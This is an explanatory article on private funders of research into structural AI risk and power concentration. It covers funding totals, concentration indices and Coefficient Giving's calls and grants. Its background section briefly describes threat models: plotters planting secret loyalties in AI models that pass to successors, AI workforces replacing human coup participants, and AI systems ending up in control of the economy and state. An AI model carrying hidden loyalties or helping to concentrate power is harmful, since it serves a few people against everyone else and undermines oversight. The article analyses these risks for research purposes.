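# Philanthropic funders of research on structural AI risk and power concentration

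## Background: structural AI risk and how private money reaches researchers

Structural AI risk is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives, institutions and the balance of power, rather than from a single accident or act of misuse. People who study it ask, for example, whether ordinary citizens would keep any influence in an automated economy, or whether a small group could use AI to take over a state. A small number of private donors and foundations pay for most of this research, so a few rich people may have determined which structural questions researchers work on. This is hard to check because the subject isn't clearly defined and the money usually changes hands more than once before it reaches researchers.

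### Accident, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to the then common habit in AI policy of sorting every danger into two categories, misuse and accidents. In misuse, somebody uses AI for a bad end, as when a political operative circulates a deepfake (a realistic but synthetic video). In an accident, the system does something its makers never intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. The paper's clearest example of what these categories leave out is nuclear deterrence.

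Deterrence works only while each state believes it could still strike back after an attack. If AI gets good enough at sifting sensor data to find hidden submarines and missiles, a state that fears for its arsenal has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wants to defend itself. AI would then have raised the odds of war without anyone misusing it or any program malfunctioning, and the war itself might involve no AI weapons.

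This gives a rough test. A risk's cause is probably structural if the risk would have stayed about the same even if the person nearest the harm had been more careful or better intentioned.

These categories can overlap, though. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, which commentators first blamed on the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They worried that a jerky ride would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The death can be described as either an accident or a structural harm. Anyone adding up grants for "structural" work therefore has to judge whether to include both a study of braking software and a study of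 the pressure on those engineers, since both could cite the crash.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also wanted social scientists and historians to join the field, which would require funding. They thought social scientists outside economics had mostly been slow to take an interest in AI.

### Disempowerment, coups and the intelligence curse

Three accounts of how AI could cause most people to lose power appeared in early 2025. They describe different processes, though funders often group them together.

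Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces the human labour they depended on. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions serve people as well as they do partly because people control them explicitly, through voting and consumer choice, for example, and partly because institutions depend on people. An economy needs workers and a state needs taxpayers, so neither can neglect them for long. If AI does the work, that dependence ends and the explicit controls weaken too. Problems in one system then spread to others, since whoever dominates the economy can usually buy influence over the government.

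People could lose control to AI gradually without anyone intending it. *Gradual disempowerment*, a short profile from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes how this might happen. A financial firm adopts AI traders and beats its rivals, so the rivals adopt them too. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI systems and the share price falls, because the AI had the better strategy. The profile also lists reasons for doubt. Advanced AI that isn't hostile might help people fix the problem, or the damage might stop well short of catastrophe. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual accounts for assuming that technical progress continues without interruption while people lose ground. That assumption needs a defence, since a country with mass unemployment and failing institutions might not keep building data centres on schedule.

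*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, concerns small groups who deliberately seize power. Hadshar's longer profile for 80,000 Hours, *Extreme power concentration*, explains the mechanism. A coup today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, or at least not to interfere. With a large enough AI workforce, the plotters could do without them. They might control military systems trained to obey a head of state instead of the law. They might plant a secret loyalty in one generation of AI, which then builds the same loyalty into its successors, or they might hack a rival's systems. Even without AI, a coup may need few people (60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967). However, coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and a group that captured one government would still be some way from controlling everything that matters.

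The intelligence curse is named after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than their peers. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that a government that lives on oil revenue has little economic reason to build schools, because it does not need productive taxpayers. In their view, every government ends up in that position if AI does most of the work and taxes on AI companies fill the treasury. Unlike oil, which eventually runs out, AI keeps improving. Citizens also can't bargain by withholding their labour, because nobody needs it.

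The record of oil states is mixed, as Drago and Laine acknowledge. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both took in slightly more than $8,000 of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 by 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths were still 109 per thousand in 2010. So rulers who depend on resource income still have considerable choice in how they treat their people, and the threats they face seem to matter as well.

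Drago and Laine suggest watching tax receipts for signs of the curse. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil brings in about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They would conclude that the curse has arrived when ordinary countries' accounts start to look like those of the oil states. But Norway would meet that test, even though it is their own best example of a country that escaped the curse. It had a stable democracy and a competent civil service before anyone found the oil. Revenue share alone is probably a less useful warning sign than they hope.

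AI-enabled power concentration, a phrase that appears in several funders' documents, means that a small group of people uses AI to gain large and lasting control over everyone else. A successful coup could cause this quickly. It could also happen without a coup through the intelligence curse, because the owners of AI would hold the wealth and governments would answer to them. Gradual disempowerment could leave a few people in control, or it could leave AI systems in control with no human in charge.

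The remedies differ too, so a grant "on power concentration" could fund very different work. Someone worried about coups would pay for audits that look for secret loyalties in AI models, or for AI that refuses illegal orders. Kulveit and colleagues want to measure how much influence people still have over the economy and the state, and to tax AI revenue progressively. Drago and Laine want technology that makes workers more useful instead of replacing them.

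### The disagreement over which matters most

Hadshar published the power concentration profile in April 2025 and updated it that December. It names power grabs, economic forces and "epistemic interference", the erosion of people's ability to understand what is happening and act together. The experts whom 80,000 Hours consulted disagreed about which is most important. The profile doesn't rank them and treats their combination as the greatest concern, because wealth makes a power grab easier, a power grab brings control over information, and a confused public can't resist either.

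Hadshar's forum post announcing the profile, *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, is more specific about where people disagree. Some fear rule by one person or very few, while others would also worry about several thousand people with unchecked power. Among those who expect a deliberate power grab, some think of the head of an AI company and others of a head of state. Some people also see little point in separating human takeover from AI takeover.

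The importance of each route to concentrated power depends partly on why concentrated power would be bad. If the main danger is a single dictator with odd values who never reflects on them, power grabs look like the most important route, because it is difficult for one person to gain sole control without one. Even then, Hadshar notes, the best time to intervene might be early, while checks and balances are eroding, when the problem looks much more like a gradual concentration of power. People often work on a remedy that helps with only one of these threats. Hadshar would like more analysis of their relative importance, and suggests that openness about who uses which AI capabilities, and with how much computing power, might help with all of them.

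In *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025), 80,000 Hours said it was unsure how likely or severe AI-enabled power grabs could be, but argued that working on them might still be more important than working on AI takeover because the area was so neglected. Several of the funders below also give a lot of weight to neglectedness, which is how little money and labour a problem receives relative to its importance. The 80,000 Hours website lists extreme power concentration among its core problems and gradual disempowerment among its "emerging priorities", a more speculative group.

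In its profile on extreme power concentration, 80,000 Hours counted a few dozen people working on the problem at a handful of organisations. As of September 2025, it knew of only one public round of grants for this work, worth $4 million, though more money was available privately.

### From donor to researcher

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, decide how much of their money to give away and, broadly, to which causes. Their foundation, Good Ventures, holds the money. Staff at Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, decide which problems within a cause to pursue, look for applicants and recommend grants. Good Ventures approves the payments. If a grant goes to a research institute, a director decides whom to hire and a researcher decides what to write, within any limits attached to the grant.

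Money can also reach researchers through fewer or more steps. Donor advisers recommend grants, but their wealthy clients make the final decision. Some organisations make grants from money they already hold, so they are both donor and grantmaker. Some recipients pass money on to others. Forethought, a research organisation that studies AI-enabled coups, has a form for people who want to work on power concentration and can sometimes help them with funding, according to 80,000 Hours.

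The main funders are these:

- Coefficient Giving makes grants across many causes, AI among them, mainly with money from Moskovitz and Tuna.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away money that comes mostly from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, through the S-Process, which turns several evaluators' estimates of value into grant amounts.
- The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI policy and also makes grants from its own funds, much of which came from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin.
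- Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs grant programmes of its own.
- The Cooperative AI Foundation pays for research on how AI systems and people can cooperate, including what happens when many AI systems interact.
- Foundations with older programmes on labour, democracy and corporate power, such as the Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network, support work on AI and power, often under other names.

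A funder can announce a call for proposals (or request for proposals, RFP), a public invitation to apply that states what it will and won't fund. It can also approach people privately or invite applications informally. Somebody who read only the formal calls would miss offers like the one under Hadshar's post, *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, where a commenter from Coefficient Giving invited anyone with plans in the area to apply for money to change careers.

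A grant may be earmarked, so that the recipient can spend it only on a stated project or subject, or it may be general support, which the recipient can spend on any of its work. Researchers tend to like general support, but it makes a donor's spending on a particular subject hard to trace. Suppose an institute employs ten researchers at $200,000 each, one of whom studies gradual disempowerment, and a donor gives $500,000 in general support, a quarter of the budget. A proportional split attributes $50,000 of the grant to gradual disempowerment. But the institute's accounts would look the same whether the director would have cut that post first without the grant, in which case the donor's money saved the whole $200,000 post, or cut it last, in which case the donor added nothing to that work.

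Earmarks reduce this problem but do not remove it. If the institute had planned to do the project anyway, an earmarked grant frees the money it would have spent on it for something else.

### What the records can show

A call for proposals is evidence that a funder wanted work on certain questions at the time, but good applications may never arrive, and the funder may end up paying for something else. A published grant list is evidence of what was paid, and usually gives the recipient, the amount and a short description of the purpose, which may contain almost no detail for general support. Neither source alone shows that the funder influenced research, because neither shows what the researcher would have studied without the money.

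80,000 Hours discloses in its profile on gradual disempowerment that Coefficient Giving is its largest funder. It ranks extreme power concentration above gradual disempowerment. These public facts don't show whether Coefficient Giving had any part in the ranking.

Acknowledgements in papers give limited evidence of who funded the work. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thanked OpenAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for institutional support. Kulveit and colleagues name no funder in their acknowledgements, and Drago and Laine thank dozens of readers and an artist but no funder. The lack of a named funder is only weak evidence that a paper had no outside funding, since an author's salary may come from an employer's general support and never appear in the paper.

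A funding call did not prompt a paper that appeared before the call opened, although private conversations about money can start long before that. Accounts from researchers and grantmakers are better evidence of motives, but they may be biased, because recipients hope for the next grant and grantmakers like to think their grants mattered. The strongest study designs come from other sciences, where some public agencies keep records of applicants who narrowly missed a grant. Economists can compare what those applicants went on to study with what the winners studied, but private funders of AI research seldom publish the names of people they turned down.

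## Field-wide totals: how much money there is and how few donors supply it

Private funders gave about $566 million to AI safety in 2025 and may give about $1.85 billion in 2026. More than half of the money in each year comes through Coefficient Giving. These totals are sums of the entries in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list of funders last updated on 1 November 2026. They cover all of AI safety, including technical work on keeping AI systems under control, so only part of the money goes to research on structural risk.

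80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* acknowledges that it is hard to know exactly how much philanthropic money the field has received. Manifund, a platform for public funding proposals and one of the funders on the list, describes many of its own numbers as best guesses.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | A staff member's post |
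| OpenAI Foundation (nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI) | $0 | $250m | Manifund's estimate from announced plans |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic (Swiss nonprofit) | $30m | $100m | Its stated maximum for the year |
| Astralis Foundation (pools money from over a dozen donors) | no figure | $100m | Job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Results of its main 2026 round |
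| Lightcone Commons (new joint fund for several donors) | $0 | $45m | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, or AISTOF (multi-donor fund for urgent grants) | about $15m | $40m | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences (Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation) | $10m | $20m | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact (training organisation) | $0 | $11m | Grants so far, extended to a full year |
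| GTR AI Safety Fund (Berlin) | no figure | about $10m | Share of a €50m pledge over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Grants so far, extended to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund (successor to the Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2m | $4m | Money left when the old fund closed |
| **Total** | **$566m** | **$1.85bn** | Sum of the rows |

### Errors in the table

Some money appears twice in the total. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6 million in 2025, and BlueDot then made about $9 million in grants of its own, almost all in 2026. AISTOF makes some of its grants through Manifund. The effect on the total is probably small, because the five rows most likely to repeat money from elsewhere (Lightcone Commons, AISTOF, BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund) add up to $108 million, or 6% of the 2026 figure.

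Grants that funders don't publish are a bigger gap. Manifund got its 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving by adding two public grant lists, which show $324.3 million from a fund for AI and $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. But Coefficient Giving has since said that its 2025 commitments to technical safety, security and field-building were $351 million, which is more than the total on its AI list. GTR and Astralis have no 2025 figure, although GTR has had grantees since 2023 and Astralis gave away more than $30 million in its first 18 months.

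Longview's row shows how much a best guess can change. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), an earlier version posted on the forum LessWrong in mid-2026, used a running total from Longview's website, which had risen from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June. Doubling that increase gives about $350 million for the full year. The November version uses the $200 million target instead. Longview now says only that it expects 2026 to be "substantially bigger" than 2025.

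### How concentrated the giving is

Economists measure how far a few firms dominate a market with the Herfindahl index. To apply it here, divide each funder's giving by the total to get its share, *s*, then square the shares and add them:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

The index is 1 if a single funder supplies all the money and 0.1 if ten funders supply equal amounts. Dividing 1 by the index therefore gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration.

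The concentration index for 2025, the sum of each funder's squared share of the total, was 0.54, equivalent to 1.85 funders of equal size. Coefficient Giving (72.2% of the total) contributed 0.522 of that, Longview (10.6%) 0.011, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (6.2%) 0.004, Macroscopic (5.3%) 0.003, and the other four funders together about 0.001.

Almost all of that comes from one row, so errors in the small rows hardly change the index. AISTOF, for example, doesn't report what it gives out each year. The mid-2026 version of the bulletin put its annual giving at $10 million, apparently by dividing the $30 million it had raised across three years. The 2025 index would be 0.55 with that figure and 0.57 without AISTOF. Leaving out Coefficient Giving's $85 million for catastrophic risks in general has a larger effect. It lowers the index to 0.48, which is still about what two equal funders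 would produce.

For 2026, Coefficient Giving's expected share falls to 54% and the index to 0.33, equivalent to three equal funders. The mid-2026 figures gave an index of about 0.38. AISTOF's total again makes little difference, since the index is 0.33 whether its 2026 giving is $40 million or the $25 million listed in Trace, Manifund's database of AI safety grants.

The OpenAI Foundation has a much larger effect on the 2026 index, which would be 0.42 without the foundation's $250 million. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that covers biological defence and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of AI models. By 1 November it had not published a list of these grants. Much of the apparent fall in the concentration of AI safety funding in 2026 therefore depends on grants that outsiders can't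 yet check.

Coefficient Giving also accounts for $591 million (46%) of the expected increase of almost $1.3 billion. The early *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time. Rising public interest in AI had not yet brought in much money from newly persuaded donors. The German technology investor Jan Beckers has since committed €50 million through GTR, but a year's spending at the fastest rate he has allowed for would be about 1% of the 2026 total.

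Growth has been uneven among the older funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's annual total rose from $33 million in 2023 to $41 million in 2024, then fell to $35 million in 2025 before rising to $64 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made many small grants to individuals, gave $5–6 million a year until 2024 and $1.2 million in 2025. It closed in August 2026.

Coefficient Giving, the dominant funder, argued in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that a more varied set of funders would make the field more resilient and let researchers explore more directions. This is some evidence that the number of funders affects what people study, although the article was also an appeal for money.

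### Whether Coefficient Giving's billion is real

In March 2026, Coefficient Giving looked unlikely to give anything close to $1 billion to AI safety that year. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its AI giving might not "increase dramatically in 2026". Staff time was the constraint. Grantmakers could enlarge grants to existing recipients or help found new organisations, which takes far more work per dollar at first but creates recipients that can use larger grants later. If the two conflicted, Berger preferred helping to found new organisations, even if that meant giving did not grow in 2026.

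According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), published in September, the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Biosecurity, which it counts separately, had received at least another $150 million by then. The bulletin's $1 billion figure looks about right, or a little low.

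Larger grants explain much of the increase. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. The largest grant for AI safety, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend). That grant was slightly larger than the $157 million that all the other funders in the table gave in total in 2025.

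Coefficient Giving now gives away more money with fewer people deciding on each grant, a form of concentration that dollar totals don't show. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The organisation made this change for speed, and it approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation.

The billion is a sum of commitments, and recipients will spend part of it after 2026. Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, is to receive $68 million over three. Much of the money is not yet in the public record. Coefficient Giving's two relevant grant lists showed about $287 million for 2026 when Manifund last checked them, and the Resolution and Redwood grants were not on them. The lists therefore cover less than a third of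 the money, which limits what they can show about the subjects the organisation favours.

### Donors behind the grantmakers

So far the calculation treats every grantmaker as an independent source of money. This was fair for the Survival and Flourishing Fund until 2025, while Jaan Tallinn was paying for its rounds. Dustin Moskovitz joined him in the main round of 2026, in which Tallinn is funding $34.1 million of the recommended grants and Moskovitz $29 million. Both also backed the first round of Lightcone Commons, and the launch announcement listed $10 million from Tallinn and about $5 million from Moskovitz. Much of the money in three of the bulletin's rows (Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons) therefore comes from the same two donors.

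Coefficient Giving also directs money from donors other than Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In 2025 it directed more than $1 billion across all its causes, from malaria to farm animals, and over $200 million of that came from outside the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving doesn't say how much of the outside money went to AI.

Two assumptions about 2026 give a range:

- Suppose Good Ventures supplies the whole $1 billion and Moskovitz's other contributions come on top. He and Tuna then provide $1.03 billion, or 56% of the field's total. If every other fund counts as one donor, apart from the money known to be Tallinn's, the index is 0.35.
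- Suppose outside donors supply a fifth of the billion, as they did across all causes in 2025. The couple's share falls to 45%. If the outside money and the pooled funds also come from many small donors, the index is about 0.22, equivalent to between four and five equal donors.

Counting donors instead of grantmakers could make the field look slightly more concentrated or much less concentrated. This depends mostly on who the clients of Coefficient Giving, Longview and Astralis are and how much each gives. For example, the money Longview distributes could come from two people or from fifty.

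The number of donors is the better guide to how fragile the field is, because if Moskovitz lost interest in AI, his grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund could disappear along with those from Coefficient Giving. But different people choose the grants at each organization. The fund's twelve part-time evaluators may like a project that Coefficient Giving's staff would reject, so an applicant with an unusual idea benefits from being able to ask both, even if the money comes from the same donor. The number of grantmakers is therefore probably a better test of the claim that a few donors determine which questions researchers study, except where a donor gives instructions about what to fund.

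Even separate donors may not be independent in a downturn. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have a lot of their wealth tied to AI. If so, a crash in AI shares could reduce giving in several rows of the table at once, while a boom could increase it and bring in new donors. The title of Smith's interview with Berger, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026), gives an idea of the sums under discussion, which include shares pledged by the founders and staff of AI companies.

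### Weiss-Blatt's map

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who studies tech culture and criticizes what she calls the "AI doom" movement, has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of AI or a halt to its development. She traces much of their funding to a few donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time. By late 2025 she had counted more than $1 billion from Moskovitz, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited her research as evidence that public distrust of AI was manufactured. A funding total can't establish that, because showing that the groups changed anyone's mind would take evidence about public opinion.

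Her October 2026 map has a much larger total of $2.879 billion, about 71% of which ($2.04 billion) is from Coefficient Giving. The total includes past grants, transfers between organisations and projected giving.

The $2.879 billion total covers grants made over many years, so it isn't annual spending, and it is five times the bulletin's figure for 2025. Including transfers can count the same money twice. If Coefficient Giving pays BlueDot $25.6 million and BlueDot passes on $9 million of it, adding both gives $34.6 million, though the donor gave only $25.6 million. Projections add money that recipients may never get. Berger's March warning illustrates how uncertain they can be, although that forecast turned out to be too cautious.

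Her figure could still be plausible as a running total. Manifund's Trace database had recorded $3.5 billion of AI safety funding by November 2026, from more than 800 funders, with dated grants going back to 2007. But most of Trace's subject labels are AI-generated and may be wrong, and Manifund enters a guess where a funder doesn't report its giving. Trace has itemised grants for only 9% of the $47 million it records for AISTOF.

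Coefficient Giving's share of the funding is 71% on Weiss-Blatt's map and 72% in the bulletin's figures for 2025. The match is partly luck, because the map's figure covers many years and includes forecasts, while the bulletin's covers a single year. For 2026, the bulletin's figures give 54%. By any reasonable count, Coefficient Giving is still far ahead of every other funder.

### The missing column for structural risk

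Neither Manifund's table nor Weiss-Blatt's total separates grants for structural risk, such as research on AI-enabled coups, from other AI safety grants, such as computing power to test AI models. Several funders list structural subjects among their interests but don't say how much they spend on them. GTR, for instance, lists power concentration and the gradual effects of AI on human development alongside cybersecurity, weapons and loss of control.

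The table also omits some of the funders that matter most for this subject. Manifund mentions the Future of Life Institute, which made eight grants worth $7.08 million in 2025, only in a note. Adding it would lower Coefficient Giving's 2025 share by less than one percentage point, so its omission matters little for the field as a whole. The Cooperative AI Foundation has no row of its own, and the Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network don't appear at all.

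A small funder could matter a great deal to research on structural risk, because the sums are so small. The $4 million public round on extreme power concentration that 80,000 Hours counted is 0.7% of the bulletin's total for 2025. A funder with 1% of the money in AI safety could have paid for that round and had more than $1 million left. Coefficient Giving's field-wide share of 72% is therefore no guide to its share of funding for research on power, which might be higher or close to zero, depending on what its staff chose to fund.

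## Coefficient Giving: what its calls and grants cover

Coefficient Giving funds several groups that could study how AI shifts power, but its published descriptions of those grants don't mention power. Its call for work on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, did not list power concentration as a topic either. Later that year, its global health staff invited research on job losses and shrinking tax revenue.

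### From GiveWell Labs to Coefficient Giving

Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, started the organisation as a partnership in 2011. They called it GiveWell Labs until August 2014 and then the Open Philanthropy Project, according to a history on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. It became independent of GiveWell in 2017 and shortened its name to Open Philanthropy around the end of 2019. Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, notes that Good Ventures has no staff of its own. Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving. Smith reported in September 2026 that most of the $7 billion the organisation has given away came from the fortune Tuna shares with Moskovitz.

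The AI grants began in 2015. Berger recalls in Coefficient Giving's annual letter that the early ones mostly paid for training programmes and new research centres, and gave recipients a lot of freedom to try different approaches. In 2019, for instance, Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a summer programme run as a side project by some students connected with Stanford. That programme became MATS, which started with five fellows and now trains around 100 people at a time. Such grants affect who works in a field more directly than which questions they choose.

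The organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, partly to show that it wanted to work with other donors. Those donors contributed over $200 million in 2025, more than twice the previous year's total, and the team that works with them has grown from two people to ten. But having more donors doesn't necessarily widen the range of views about what to fund, since the same staff advise all of them.

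### The AI governance call

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance listed six subject areas. Research on power concentration could have fitted under any of them. The last column below gives possible projects that the call does not mention.

| Subject area | What the call wanted | A project on power that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI governance | Model evaluations, security for AI models, ways to check claims without exposing private data | Security that stops plotters from stealing a model |
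| Policy development | Government policies in enough detail to debate and implement | Rules on whose orders military AI may obey |
| Frontier company policy | Company practices such as incident reporting and outside audits | Audits that look for secret loyalties |
| International AI governance | Cooperation among important states | Agreements that stop one state from using AI to dominate the rest |
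| Law | Research on liability, antitrust and other legal tools | Antitrust remedies against a company with a large lead |
| Strategic analysis and threat modelling | Research on how AI could cause catastrophe, and how soon | Accounts of how a coup or gradual disempowerment would unfold |

The call mentions audits and antitrust law but doesn't connect either to concentrated power. Antitrust is especially ambiguous, because a lawyer could have applied under "law" to study either how to break up a company that has pulled far ahead in AI or how to relax the rules so that leading companies can agree to slow down. The second would mean closer cooperation among the firms that already dominate.

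Coefficient Giving excluded governance work unless it was likely to be highly relevant to global catastrophic risks from AI. Its two examples of catastrophe were malicious people misusing AI and humans losing control of autonomous systems. These are close to the misuse and accident categories that Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought left out structural causes. They were only examples, though, and Coefficient Giving also stated the test another way in its call, asking for work on effects on the scale of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world roughly as much as the industrial revolution did. A study of AI-enabled coups would easily pass both versions. Gradual disempowerment fits the second better, because it could happen without misuse or a sudden loss of control. A study of how hiring software affects trade unions would probably fail both, unless the applicant could connect it to a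 lasting loss of public influence.

Coefficient Giving said that applicants who knew its general outlook on AI had better odds, although it expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. Researchers therefore had a reason to describe their work in terms of catastrophe, whatever their reasons for doing it. It's impossible to tell from a list of grants whether a researcher changed subject or only changed how the proposal introduced the work.

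The usual first grant was $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Coefficient Giving preferred to leave smaller grants to other funders, but people those funders had rejected could still apply. It favored research by people with a track record who worked at, or closely with, an established institution, and it set a higher bar for general support than for specific projects. These rules are reasonable for a funder that is short of staff, but they suit a young subject less well, because a historian who wants $50,000 to study why soldiers refuse to join coups falls outside the usual range.

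More than 20 other philanthropists had asked Coefficient Giving to tell them about promising grants of this kind, so an applicant who impressed its staff could receive money from several donors.

### Why technical safety grew faster

Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. It made more than 200 such grants in 2025, averaging less than $785,000 each. Berger's letter gives no matching figure for governance.

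Berger attributes the rise to AI models becoming capable enough by early 2025 for researchers to test many safety ideas by experiment. The technical team concluded that the field now had useful lines of research but lacked money and people. The team then published a detailed call on several priority research directions and changed its approval process to make decisions faster.

This is fairly good evidence that a detailed call can move a lot of money into chosen subjects within a year. It is weaker evidence that the call changed what researchers wanted to study, because some of them would have been drawn to the same experiments anyway as models improved.

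Berger's reasoning also suggests why structural research might grow more slowly. Researchers can run a model thousands of times to study whether it deceives its users, but they can't run an automated economy repeatedly to see whether citizens keep their influence. Experts also still disagree about which route to concentrated power matters most. If grantmakers wait for agreed methods before expanding a field, research on structural risk may expand later than research on deception, even if both matter equally.

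### From open calls to grants that staff seek out

After the governance call closed, Coefficient Giving moved staff time from it to finding and filling gaps. The previous month, Luke Muehlhauser, one of its grantmakers, had written in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (lukeprog, 2025) that funders received no promising applications for most of the activities they wanted to support. His examples included policy work in neglected countries and better model specifications, the documents that describe how an AI model should behave. These are relevant to structural risk because a specification could instruct a model to refuse to help with a coup.

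Berger agrees that waiting for applications has limits. He writes that for many of the best grants, staff first had to recruit a founder or more or less create an organisation. But he also warns that a funder working this way can start to believe it has all the answers and treat recipients "almost like subcontractors". Under the older approach, staff would fund any proposal that promised enough good per dollar, whatever its strategy. That left more of the choice to applicants, who often know their subject better than staff do.

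Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind in September 2026, combining a public call with a search for founders. According to *About Project Tailwind*, the organisation uses talent scouts, pays a bounty to people who refer successful founders, and is doing more direct outreach to candidates. *Build something important* lists projects for founders, each endorsed by a grantmaker who wants to fund it. People can also propose their own ideas.

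Tailwind offers much larger sums than the governance call. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists $200,000 to $2 million for developing an idea, $2 million to $20 million for launching an organisation, and $20 million to more than $200 million for building a large one. Tailwind exists to create new organisations, whereas the governance call discouraged new organisations with broad aims. But Tailwind's test of relevance is at least as strict, because Coefficient Giving automatically filters out proposals that aren't directly related to catastrophic risks from AI. A founder who wanted to measure how much influence people keep over the economy, as Kulveit and colleagues recommend, would have to make the link to catastrophic risk obvious.

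The much smaller Transformative AI Fund prefers to let anyone apply at any time. Its managers argue in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) that this finds projects nobody thought to ask for, and they expect a meaningful share of their best grants to go to such projects. They have an interest in making this argument because their fund offers open applications. Still, it seems strong for structural risk, where a funder can't yet be confident that its list of gaps is right.

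In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a post advertising jobs on its AI teams, Coefficient Giving estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. The lower figure would pay for seven rounds the size of its $4 million round on extreme power concentration. Hiring or losing one grantmaker who cares about the subject could therefore change the subject's funding substantially.

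### What the grant records show

Several Coefficient Giving grantees work on governance, economics or the broader effects of AI. The largest relevant grants in the records below are for general support or whole programmes.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | February 2025 | $2,995,207 | General support |
| GovAI | February 2025 | $441,613 | Building the field of AI governance |
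| University of Oxford | About 2025 | $5,423,018 | Oxford AI Governance Initiative |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | 2025 | $3,600,000 | Research on AI trends and impacts |
| Epoch AI | February 2025 | $4,132,488 over two years | General support for research on AI trends, including help with forecasting economic effects |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | 2025 | $11,510,081 over two years | General support for a think tank on AI policy, computing power and international governance |
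| Epoch AI | 2026 | $68 million over three years | Renewal and expansion, with new programmes on the economics of AI |

The first five rows come from the grant list that Coefficient Giving published under its old name, Open Philanthropy. Longterm Wiki reproduces the fuller descriptions of the first Epoch grant, in *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)*, and of the think tank's grant, in *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*. The last row comes from Coefficient Giving's September 2026 update.

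The five grants from Open Philanthropy's list appear in a run of 25 entries. The 24 entries that give an amount total $27.9 million. None of the 25 titles mentions power, coups, democracy or labour, so a strict count of grants for structural research is zero. A generous count would include the full value of the five grants to GovAI, Oxford, MIT and Epoch, which is $16.6 million, or 59% of the total. Based on the titles alone, the true share could be anywhere between zero and 59%. It is probably well below 59%, because these groups also study subjects such as the growth of computing power and safety standards for AI models.

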